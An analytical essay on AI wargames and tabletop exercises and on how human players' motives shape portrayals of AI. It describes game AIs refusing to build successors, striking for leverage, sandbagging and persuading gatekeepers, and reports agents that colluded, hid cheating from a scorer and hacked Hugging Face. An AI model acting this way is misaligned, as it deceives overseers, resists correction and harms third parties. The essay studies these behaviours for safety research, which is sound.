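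The same circularity appears outside the AI Futures Project. At a retreat, Contrary Research ran a simulation for five teams in which an AI system acted as game master and narrated the results. The game covered mid-2026 to mid-2028 in six rounds. Its sample moves included poaching researchers from the company OpenBrain and releasing the model Agent-2, both of which come from *AI 2027*. If an AI game master works from that scenario, its rulings are not independent of it, and it would hardly be surprising if the results matched.

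Organisers can at least tell players which assumptions they have built into the game. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that their games assumed fairly rapid technological progress, which experts disagree about, and stressed this bias in every debrief. They also asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved actions. Later readers can use these records to check the facilitator's influence, although the records don't remove it.

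The AI Futures Project has a reasonable defence, because it claims only that the exercises helped to inform its own thinking and that of many participants, not that they confirmed the forecast. It also obtained independent forecasts of AI timelines, takeoff and revenue from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Both are ways to bring in outside opinions, although people who find the whole approach unconvincing are probably less likely to write an alternative.

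Even if a game's odds are wrong, it can expose gaps that its designers had missed, which researchers can then investigate without relying on the game's rulings. In the China game, the American companies' safety tests failed to catch the AI's misalignment because they mainly looked for outrageous actions that this AI would never have taken. The participant who described the game knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, which require realistic environments that are hard to build.

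The same game raised a less obvious point about Taiwan, the largest source of new computing power. During the game, missile strikes destroyed data centres with much of the world's existing supply. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month. If strikes destroy 80 units, a month of Taiwan's production goes from 3% of the total to 15%, so the island becomes more valuable just as tensions are at their worst. The participant noted that a new type of AI that needed different chips could have a similar effect without a war. The participant noticed this because of the game, though someone could have worked it out without playing.

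Exercises also show human reactions, which a scenario's writers can't easily produce alone. In the Washington exercise, experienced people responded to a rogue AI by switching off everything, including systems that might have helped them. Real officials might well do the same, whether or not the AI would have won.

The *Wargaming Handbook* makes a similar case with a Russian naval game from the academic year 1902–03. The report on the game argued that Japan's best option was to attack the Russian fleet by surprise, without declaring war. Japan attacked Port Arthur this way in February 1904. Admiral Rozhestvensky, who had umpired the game, seems to have ignored the report. The handbook concludes that wargames cannot predict the future but are good at showing that something is plausible, as opposed to probable. One famous success doesn't show how often wargames are right, but the distinction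 applies well to AI exercises. A single game is enough to show that a danger deserves thought, but estimating how likely it is requires odds that come from somewhere other than the person running the game.

### Second opinions, published odds and reruns

Organisers could reduce the facilitator's influence by asking several people to rule on important moves. If four adjudicators make independent errors of similar size, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about half as much as one person's. But if all four set an AI's chance of persuading someone 20 percentage points too high, the average will be 20 points too high as well. A panel drawn entirely from people who admire *AI 2027* would mostly reproduce its assumptions. A better panel might include a former minister's aide, a network engineer and someone who expects AI progress to be slow.

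The adjudicators should also write down their estimates before they talk. Mouat's list of adjudication methods includes both a military judgement panel and "Senior Officer Present", and a panel can easily turn into "Senior Officer Present" if everyone waits for the most eminent member to speak. Writing down four numbers takes about a minute, so organisers could do it for the few moves that decide a game.

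Publishing the odds would help even if there were only one adjudicator. The *Wargaming Handbook* calls for outcomes and the reasons for them to be clear and open to scrutiny. If a report stated that the AI's plan had needed four successes at 90% each, a reader who thought 60% more realistic could calculate that its chance of winning falls from 66% to 13%. The reader couldn't do this if the report described each step only as "likely". When players call something impossible or certain to happen, Mouat recommends asking them what percentage chance they would give it. He also observes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance.

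Published odds cannot show what the President would have done if the second step had failed, because nobody played that version. To find out, organisers have to run the game again with one assumption changed.

The handbook describes a similar business wargame. FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, wanted to test a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different partner would be better. The head of the company refused to accept this, so the team repeated the game several times with different base assumptions and got the same result each time. When he eventually gave in and asked why nobody had told him it was such a dumb idea, an employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss". A conclusion that holds under different assumptions deserves more trust than one from a single game, but players who already disliked the merger could have reached the same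 answer every time.

Some AI exercises have been rerun with the same scenario and different participants. Smith and colleagues reported on four runs of their robot scenario, and Shamir and colleagues held exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Reruns can show whether a reaction is peculiar to one group of people, but not how much the outcome depends on an assumption that every run shares, such as how fast the AI improves.

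For AI games, the most useful assumption to change between runs is probably the odds of persuasion or the pace of progress, while keeping the AI's goals the same instead of drawing them again. An AI Futures game takes 8 to 14 people four hours, so each rerun takes 32 to 56 person-hours, and one rerun proves little because people vary so much. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that wargames are normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, and lists adjudication teams among the variables that are hard to control. Using the same players again doesn't solve the problem, because they already know what the AI did last time.

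An easier method is to rerun only the rulings. Organisers could write up the game as it stood at each decisive move and ask ten facilitators who do not know what happened next to rule on it. If nine of them would have let the AI's plan succeed, the original result did not depend much on who ran the game. If they split evenly, the organisers could return to that move with a new group, announce that the plan had failed, and play the remaining rounds.

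## Which human motives and social habits do players bring to the role?

A card or a dice roll may set the AI's goals, but the person playing it still brings human habits to the role. People bargain, look for allies they trust, dislike being replaced and try not to bore others. An AI might do some of these things for good reasons, so a move that looks human isn't necessarily a mistake. A useful test is whether an agent that had never been human would make the same move, given the same goals and situation.

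Analysts need to check a player's assigned goals before attributing the AI's behavior to human motives. Adler rolled dice to set his AI's priorities, and the
 result put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. If his AI fought to stay alive, he was following his instructions rather than acting out a person's fear of death.

### AIs that refused to build a successor

A comment on David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a tabletop exercise in which every AI was misaligned, and all of them refused to turn themselves into superintelligences because they doubted they could control the result. Their refusal seems similar to that of employees who won't train their own replacements.

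Manheim reaches the same conclusion without relying on anyone's feelings. A company discards each model once it has a better one, so an AI that helps build the next model is helping to replace itself. The new model may also have different goals, because nobody knows how to pass goals on reliably. An AI with any goals for the future would lose by handing power to a system with different ones, even if it didn't mind being switched off.

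But refusing may achieve nothing if a rival company's AI goes ahead, as another commenter pointed out. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of getting what it wants if it builds a successor. If it refuses and all its rivals refuse too, the chance is 50%. If it refuses and a rival goes ahead, the chance is 5%. Let *r* be the probability that all the rivals refuse. Refusing is then the better choice if

0.5*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) > 0.3

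which means that *r* has to be above about 56%. An AI that knows little about its rivals could hardly be so confident. In the AI Futures games, however, one person often plays every AI faction, and that person knows that the rivals will refuse because they decide for all of them. If one person also played all the AIs in the exercise with the refusals, the hardest part of the problem disappeared.

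The refusal also depended on a belief that a successor is very hard to control. One commenter objected that alignment might be just beyond human ability but easy for a machine slightly smarter than us. Another thought an AI could improve itself in small steps and keep its values, which would be more like learning than being replaced. People who attend these exercises probably worry about alignment more than most, and they are likely to bring that worry to the AI they play.

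The openness of the refusal looks more human than the refusal itself. A commenter argued that an AI which understood its position would see no point in refusing requests, because the developers would train the next version not to. Someone else replied that this training might fail if the model could tell it apart from real work. Either way, the AI has to consider that it might be retrained, whereas a human employee who refuses an order may expect to lose their job but not to have their character changed.

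Organisers could test whether a player's own fear of replacement is affecting the game by offering the AI a successor that is certain to share all its goals but will replace it. Unless the role card lists survival as a goal, the AI should accept at once, so a player who hesitates is probably thinking about their own death.

### Withholding work until trusted people hold power

In another game based on *AI 2027*, the Trump administration and its allies took over an American AI company. The company's AI then refused to do more work on capabilities until people it trusted held power there. The United States was still racing China, and the AI was willing to sabotage China's progress while it waited. A participant, apparently describing the same game, said the AI followed its specification, which included a flourishing human future, but didn't trust the new leadership to do the same.

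The AI's refusal to work is a strike, which is a very human way to get something. But bargaining makes sense for any agent that has something others need and can't simply take what it wants. The company needed the AI's work to stay ahead of China, so stopping work gave the AI leverage. The sabotage is harder to explain as bargaining. By slowing China down, the AI made waiting less damaging to the company, which weakened its own threat to withhold work. It may have done this because a Chinese victory would have been bad for its goals, or the player may have felt some loyalty to the American side.

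A human strike works partly because the employer can't alter the strikers, whereas an AI company can retrain its model or go back to an earlier version. If that takes two weeks, the company's leaders will give up power only if a two-week delay would be worse for them than losing their positions. The AI player therefore needs a reason why retraining would fail or take too long.

A tabletop exercise encourages players to make deals. In their structured game, Avin and colleagues had players negotiate every turn before choosing their actions. In Adler's game, the President sat directly across the table from the AI. Talking to the President takes no preparation, while copying the AI to another data centre requires a technical plan and a ruling from the facilitator. Most people also find it hard to betray someone they'll be having lunch with. An AI wouldn't face that social pressure, so players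 may make it too willing to negotiate and too reluctant to break a promise.

The AI had good reason to care who ran the company, since the company's leaders could change the AI's specification. But the player's own politics could easily have decided which leaders the AI trusted. A real AI might trust other people or nobody. It might ask for rules that limit any leader, such as a published specification that no single person can change. Organisers could check for political bias by rerunning the game with a takeover led by politicians the AI player likes.

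An AI might still want human allies without feeling any affection for them. A commenter on Manheim's essay imagined an AI that expects its developers to delete it and hopes that someone will revive it one day. It might prefer helping humans to helping an unaligned superintelligence, because it knows what people are like and some of them keep their word. An AI could work this out from what it had learned about people from their writing.

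### Playing to the room

One person played an aligned AI but didn't tell the other players it was aligned. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what the AI could do, the player announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the player explained that the AI had been "ensuring a smooth transition to a post-AGI world".

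The person who told this story called it one of the "very funny" ones they had heard. An aligned AI could have good reasons to hold back its abilities, especially if it didn't trust the people who would use them. It's much harder to see why it would frighten its own side without explaining why. The AI may have expected nobody to believe an explanation, since a misaligned AI would give the same one. But the secret also made the game more exciting and gave it a good ending, and a real AI would have no interest in either.

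The wish to entertain can also lead players to have the AI act too early. A misaligned AI might do best by being helpful and unremarkable for a year. In a four-hour game, that could mean doing nothing interesting for most of the session while a dozen people wait for something to happen. Many players would rather try a bold plan and lose than wait that long.

Retelling adds a further bias. Suppose one game in ten has a funny twist, and people are five times as likely to retell those games as the others. Funny games would then make up about 36% of the retold stories. A reader who knows the exercises only from anecdotes will think AI players behave more strangely than they usually do.

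Players also bring ideas from stories they have read about AI. Another commenter on Manheim's essay noted that the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also has AIs that are wary of building their successors. A player who remembered this idea from the book could have their AI refuse to build a successor without asking whether that suited the AI on their card. Readers of *AI 2027*, another such story, already know one way a misaligned AI might behave.

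A familiar plot can still be right, because its author may have reasoned carefully. But ten players who follow the same plot provide only one argument, so counting their games separately would make the evidence look ten times as strong as it is.

Language models are trained on these stories too, so a player who follows the usual plot, or bargains as a person would, could portray the AI accurately by accident. This is the best argument for relying on human instincts in the role. It is stronger for the early rounds, when the AI resembles today's models, than for later ones in which a superintelligence has had much more training.

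### How a role changes the player's judgement

The role also affects what a player believes is happening, as Babcock and colleagues found with the two sides of a legal dispute. Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people identical data but different roles, and the roles led to significantly different forecasts, according to Avin and colleagues.

Suppose the company in an AI game delays a new training run by a month. The AI player may see a plot to replace the AI, the safety team's player may see a sensible precaution, and China's player may see a trick. Each player acts on their own interpretation, and by the next round the AI player may be defending the AI against a plot that never existed.

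This bias helps when the character is human, but nobody knows whether an AI would have it, or in which direction. A model that has learned to agree with its developers might give them too much benefit of the doubt, while a player whose card says "misaligned" might give them too little.

Avin and colleagues take these experiments as a reason to use larger and more varied groups. That works for the game as a whole, since the roles have conflicting aims, but it doesn't help with the AI role if only one person plays it. Organisers could give the same public information to an observer without a role, and ask both people to estimate how likely the company is to shut the AI down. If the AI player says 80% and the observer says 30%, the role card has probably affected the player's judgement.

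### The AI-box experiment

In tabletop exercises, the facilitator usually decides whether the AI has persuaded someone. In the AI-box experiment, which Yudkowsky devised in 2002, the person playing the AI has to actually persuade another person. The player acts as an AI sealed in a computer, and a volunteer called the gatekeeper decides whether to release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours.

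Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after the first two games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or simply saying no. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say they have provided one, and both must treat it as real within the game. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or threaten them in real life. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper freely chooses to let the AI out, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper also has the last word in any dispute about the rules.

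Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he agreed to after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two.

Five games are too few for a good estimate of how often this works. If each game had the same chance of success, three wins in five would be compatible with a chance anywhere from 15% to 95%. The players also differed. For the early games, Yudkowsky chose people who wanted to keep AIs in boxes and said they couldn't imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them, while the later volunteers seemed to him to be mostly curious.

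The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game said he had tried to ignore the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to win. A real guard wouldn't be curious about how someone will play the AI, but could be just as curious about a real AI.

It isn't obvious which stakes are most realistic. A real gatekeeper would risk far more than a few thousand dollars. But a bet gives the volunteer a reason to say no even if they are convinced that their character should say yes. A game without money may therefore be closer to reality for someone who takes the part seriously. A real AI could also offer real rewards, which the rules forbid.

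The players may reveal only who won. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have resisted, and the secrecy also spares both players embarrassment. But it prevents anyone else from checking whether the gatekeeper was convinced as the character or as a person playing a game. A real guard might share the character's doubts but wouldn't be playing a game. Other researchers also can't test the argument on new people or assess whether an AI could have made it.

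Yudkowsky's two expensive losses are evidence against some readers' suspicion that he faked the results, and they also show that he had no irresistible method. The gatekeeper from the third game continued to support boxing AIs where it makes sense, so whatever persuaded him didn't change his mind about the policy. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they show that a human can persuade some people who feel sure they'll refuse, which is a reason not to rely on a guard's confidence.

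Yudkowsky stopped playing the AI in these games because he didn't like who he became when he started to lose, and one loss ruined that day and the next for him. Pride probably made him try harder, but in a tabletop exercise it could also make an AI player stick with a failing plan that a system without pride would drop.

### How persuasive are real AIs?

The participant who watched AIs win by persuasion in an AI Futures game doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion.

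In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the average shift compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
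| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

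The AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters when it had to keep its messages to about 50 words and take a minute and a half over each. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

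This makes human charm a poor guide to how an AI persuades. An AI player trying to win over the President will probably try to build rapport, as people do. In the experiments, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI beat them by six points. An AI player at a table talks at human speed, so even an excellent one is like the AI with limits.

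A facilitator can correct for this by making persuasion easier, but may go too far. Among people who opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of them would probably have crossed the midpoint without the conversation. A 90% chance of the AI winning over a hostile president in one conversation would be far above any rate measured here. A president also has more at stake than a survey participant, and has staff who will argue back.

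The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If AI's effect had faded at a constant rate, it would have halved about every three and a half months, or roughly once per round of an AI Futures game. A facilitator who lets one talk persuade a minister for the rest of the game therefore gives the AI more lasting influence than these results support.

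However, an AI adviser could speak to the minister every morning, not just once, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. The experiments also matched strangers in text chats, so they don't show how an AI would do against an adviser the minister has known for 20 years. The participant is reasonable to doubt that persuasion would be as fast and certain as it is in the games, but the case for claiming that real AIs can't out-argue people is much weaker.

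### Agents that cared about their score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

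The report by METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the test was scored, whereas a person playing the AI might say that it wanted freedom, power or more computers. The agents had already found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that even she was surprised by "how obsessively" the agents thought about the scorer.

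Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. A player who portrays an AI as afraid of death would be unlikely to think of doing this.

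Other parts of the incident look quite human. The agents shared work, recruited volunteers and let one agent organise much of the effort. This supports the idea that models trained on human writing pick up human ways of cooperating. It also suggests that a player's instincts may be a better guide to how AIs work together than to their goals.

This was one incident at one company, and most of the activity came from a single internal model. The investigators inferred the agents' motives partly from their written reasoning, which may not fully explain their actions. The agents were also taking a test, so they had a score to care about. A superintelligence could have much longer plans. Even so, the incident fits a broader pattern. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them.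 Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

Organisers could write this kind of motive on the card. The AI in the game with the strike apparently had one already, since a participant described its values as a mix of following the specification and short-sighted "reward hacking" (getting a good score without doing the task properly). But participants recalled the fight over who ran the company. A struggle for power is easier for a person to act out than an obsession with a scoring program, and much more fun to watch.

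### Written messages and separate rooms

Two easy changes could reduce the social pressure on the AI player. Organisers could let the AI communicate only in writing, or put its player in another room.

An AI player who communicates only in writing can't respond to a raised eyebrow or win sympathy with a friendly tone of voice. The messages also leave a record of what the AI said to persuade someone. But typing is slow. At the debaters' pace of 95 seconds for a 54-word reply, a player who did nothing else could send 19 replies in a half-hour round, or about 1,000 words. Shared among 11 other players, that is fewer than two replies each. Preparing messages before the game would help, as long as events didn't make them useless.

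Players also bring their own motives to games played through written messages. The AI-box games took place entirely by text, and they still involved curiosity, pride and money.

A separate room does more to stop the AI player from performing for an audience. That player can let the AI do nothing for an hour without watching everyone else get bored. The other players can also discuss a shutdown without the AI player overhearing, although the facilitator has to decide whether a real AI could have listened through their phones. Somebody has to carry messages between the rooms, which adds to the delays. The people playing governments and companies should stay together so they can still bargain face to face.

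No one has properly tested either change in an AI wargame. Organisers could randomly assign the people playing AIs to sit at the table or in a separate room with a keyboard, give them all the same goals, and count how often they make deals, keep promises and act openly. If the two groups behave alike, organisers should look for the cause in what the players believe and have read rather than in the room.

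Players who fear being replaced by AI, or who have a favourite story about it, will bring that to any exercise. To counter this, the facilitator could ask players to name which goal on their card each important move serves, and to write down what the AI would do if it didn't care about its own survival. This takes a minute or two per move. Players can always invent a justification, but some will notice that they don't have one.

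## What do exercises show when nobody plays the AI?

An exercise without an AI player avoids the effects of that player's half-hour turns, missing ideas and fear of being replaced. If a result appears both with and without an AI player, those factors can't be its only cause. Two long series of exercises allow this comparison. In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology that the teams develop. In RAND's Day After exercises, the AI follows a script.

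### Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried a role-play about AI strategy in July 2017. It had no fixed structure until a 2019 workshop added the technology tree, the research dice and the four teams of governments and companies. On each turn, the teams commit to their moves in secret, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. Besides its research, a team may take two "policy actions" of any kind, such as passing a law or offering a treaty. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power (roughly, its ability to attract, coerce and hack), and uses these numbers to decide how moves turn out.

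Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from the 43 games in a session with the three senior facilitators. An expert in elicitation, which uses structured questions to draw out people's judgements, led the session. The facilitators discussed what decision-makers should hear about AI's impact over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed their views.

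The facilitators had seen much the same pattern in many games. Companies raced each other towards more powerful AI. Teams lined up by nationality, with an American bloc facing a Chinese one. Governments were slow to react. Teams did reach international agreements, but they found it hard to cooperate and harder to make an agreement last. Cyberattacks and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

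These results did not depend on anyone imagining a superior mind, but the game's rules may have produced some of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as being about race-like conditions, so its players could hardly avoid a race. The dice rules also favor racing. Suppose a company rolls one die for each of its five units of research talent, and a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. The chance of success is 60%. If the company moves two units to safety research, the chance falls to 42%, and a rival may finish first. A player who follows the odds will race, whatever they think real companies would do.

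The limit on policy actions could also make governments look slow. A government has to fit diplomacy, law and defence into two actions per turn, while a company's main business, AI research, has its own allocation. The resulting scarcity of attention is realistic for a president, but a real government has thousands of officials who can work on different problems at once.

The national blocs are harder to explain this way. Four teams can pair off in three ways, and only one of these puts each company with its own government. Nothing forced the players to choose it, and some didn't, like the Alphabet player who broke a research ban that Washington had promoted. The blocs probably reflect players' knowledge of the real rivalry between the United States and China, and role-play uses that sort of knowledge well.

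Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game primarily a teaching tool, although they think its open-ended moves also make it useful for exploring plausible futures. One of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and facilitators who want to teach that lesson may best remember the games that illustrated it. The researchers also note that supply-chain disruptions and cyber incidents often come up, but the game's focus on strategy leaves no room to explore them in detail. They say that tabletop exercises often simplify situations that only a full-scale wargame could model closely, and that such a wargame may last more than a week and take a year to plan.

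### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's exercises take much less time. Ten to 16 people discuss a crisis for two hours, over two turns, with no preparation. According to Rich Girven of RAND, its researchers had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios by the time it published its first report on the series in October 2025. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". According to the centre's web page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, there have now been hundreds of simulations.

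The scenario closest to an AI Futures game is Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 people in total. Each group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the US president. The facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Seventeen participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between sessions. The fourth group had 11 officials and no analysts, while the third had one official and 11 analysts.

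Participants represented the interests of their assigned office but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held it, and some played positions they knew from direct experience. This is much easier than switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one halfway through a game, let alone playing a superintelligence.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

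The groups wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess would do serious damage.

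Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks made some of them lean towards more aggressive action before they knew who the attacker was.

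In the second turn, a week later, the committee gets confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished Washington had set up a private channel to Beijing beforehand. All four also wanted to strike back at the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on what civilians should do. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

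Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications networks that any large response would depend on.

### FlowGPT in three European countries

Shamir and colleagues used the same two-turn method with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The officials played cabinet members in a country where criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The fictional government had funded FlowGPT's developer and publicly backed it.

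In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal abilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. A government can pressure a company it funds, but this gives it no control over copies that criminals already have.

FlowGPT has no goals of its own, so neither the players nor the scenario's writers had to guess what a superintelligence would want. The officials' difficulties were political and administrative. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. To act against the developer, the government would have had to admit a mistake and turn against a strategic asset. The officials couldn't test the model independently, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They also lacked a basic assessment of which public systems were exposed, so it was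 hard to decide what to protect first.

The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. They found international negotiation necessary but too slow to help during the crisis. They preferred giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general public warning or staying silent.

The script's writers decided that the government had backed the developer, so the exercise can't show how often governments will face that conflict of interest. But the reactions came from the officials, who know better than most people how their own ministries behave.

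### What a script adds and what it leaves out

In a scripted exercise, every group faces nearly the same attack, so differences between groups mostly come from the people in them. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which weakens the comparison a little.

Keeping the AI silent in Robot Insurgency is a good design choice. Because the script gives the AI no known motives, the writers are less tempted to give it human ones. The participants still had to guess at its motives, and some asked for an analysis of its psychology so that they could communicate with it. They may well have imagined it as too much like a person. Real officials could make the same mistake in a crisis, so the exercise can usefully reveal this mirror-imaging among participants, whereas mirror-imaging by someone playing the AI would distort the simulated crisis.

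The biggest drawback of a scripted AI is that it can't respond to the players. RAND's groups all face the same second turn, whatever they recommended in the first. A committee that isolated every suspicious data centre at once would still learn a week later that the AI had spread around the world. This makes the exercise similar to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, in which players discuss their choices but those choices don't change the scenario. The exercise can show what a committee would recommend but not whether the recommendation would work.

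Writers could prepare a different continuation for each decision, but the number of versions grows quickly. If a committee has five options per round, the writers need five versions of the second round, 25 of the third, and 78,125 of the eighth, which is as far as a four-hour AI Futures game can go.

Three of the four groups planned their response without anyone raising the possibility that the AI controlled the networks they would use. This oversight had no consequences in the scripted exercise, but an AI player could have listened in, forged an order from the President or cut the line to Beijing, and the groups would have had to deal with it.

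The script also reflects its writers' assumptions about how AI goes wrong. The RAND team chose to emphasise loss of control, so the AI turned out to be rogue in all four runs, and the runs are not evidence of how likely this is. The scripted AI attacks openly, whereas in some AI Futures games the AI gains power by advising leaders and slowly changing their minds. Officials who have practised only with Robot Insurgency have prepared for an AI that reveals itself through a disaster, and may be no better at noticing one that gains power by being helpful.

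Nobody in Robot Insurgency plays China, either. All four groups wanted to work with China, but no one was there to refuse, ask for something in return or suspect a trick. This matters because role-play predicted decisions better than expert analysis when opposing sides bargained, but not in Green's Panalba case, where the board had no opponent. Officials from different departments can still argue with each other in a committee, but there is little evidence that their discussion would predict a real decision better than careful analysis.

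### Findings that appear with and without an AI player

Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, is a useful comparison because its AI isn't an attacker. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks Washington for support. Participants had to decide whether to believe either timeline, and wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

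The table compares these exercises with the games in which someone plays the AI. Its last column gives the likeliest source of each finding.

| Finding | Nobody plays the AI | Someone plays the AI | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can't check for themselves what an AI can do | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Europe | Companies' own tests missed a misaligned AI | Participants, and one facilitator's ruling |
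| Governments respond too late | Intelligence Rising, Europe | The AI escaped before a worldwide shutdown was complete | Participants, turn limits and rulings |
| People reach for the off switch | Robot Insurgency | Washington exercise | Participants |
| Cooperation between rivals is needed but difficult | Intelligence Rising, Robot Insurgency, Europe | China couldn't secure a pause | Participants |
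| Companies or countries race | Intelligence Rising, Two Moonshots | AI Futures games | The premise |
| The AI bargains, persuades or refuses work | No | Yes | AI player and facilitator |

The inability to check an AI is the best-supported finding. It appeared with an AI that hid its goals, one that attacked openly, one that criminals misused and one that may have been less capable than its developer claimed. A poor performance by the AI player can't explain all of these cases. Checking is hard because the companies that build the systems have most of the expertise and information, and they have an interest in what the government concludes.

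Players also repeatedly wanted to switch systems off, but the exercises differed on whether this was possible. In the Washington exercise, governments shut down AI internationally within a few months. The officials and analysts in Robot Insurgency doubted that the United States could organise a wide shutdown even of its own robots and infrastructure. They wanted to know which systems to unplug first, how to get the companies that ran them to cooperate, and how much damage the shutdown itself would do. So the impulse seems to reflect how people really respond, while the success of the Washington shutdown depended more on rulings during the game.

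Racing appears in almost every exercise, but it should count for much less as a finding because it is often part of the setup. Intelligence Rising is about a race, Two Moonshots begins with one, and the AI Futures exercise opens with the United States and China both running superhuman coders. These games can show what people do during a race but provide little evidence that one will happen.

The AI's own strategies appear only in exercises where somebody plays it, but their absence from the others isn't evidence that a real AI wouldn't use them. A scripted AI that never speaks can't go on strike or win over a minister, however likely such behaviour is in reality. Exercises without an AI player keep that player's biases out of the findings about governments, but their findings about the AI depend on a writer's imagination instead of a player's.

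### Similar designers and similar guests

One objection is that the two kinds of exercise aren't independent. Intelligence Rising began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which studied extreme risks. RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or national security, then added people recommended by those invitees or by its own AI experts. Robot Insurgency's donors included Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all well-known funders of work on AI risk, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The European exercises took their picture of the risks from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. People in these circles have often read the same scenarios as the participants in AI Futures games.

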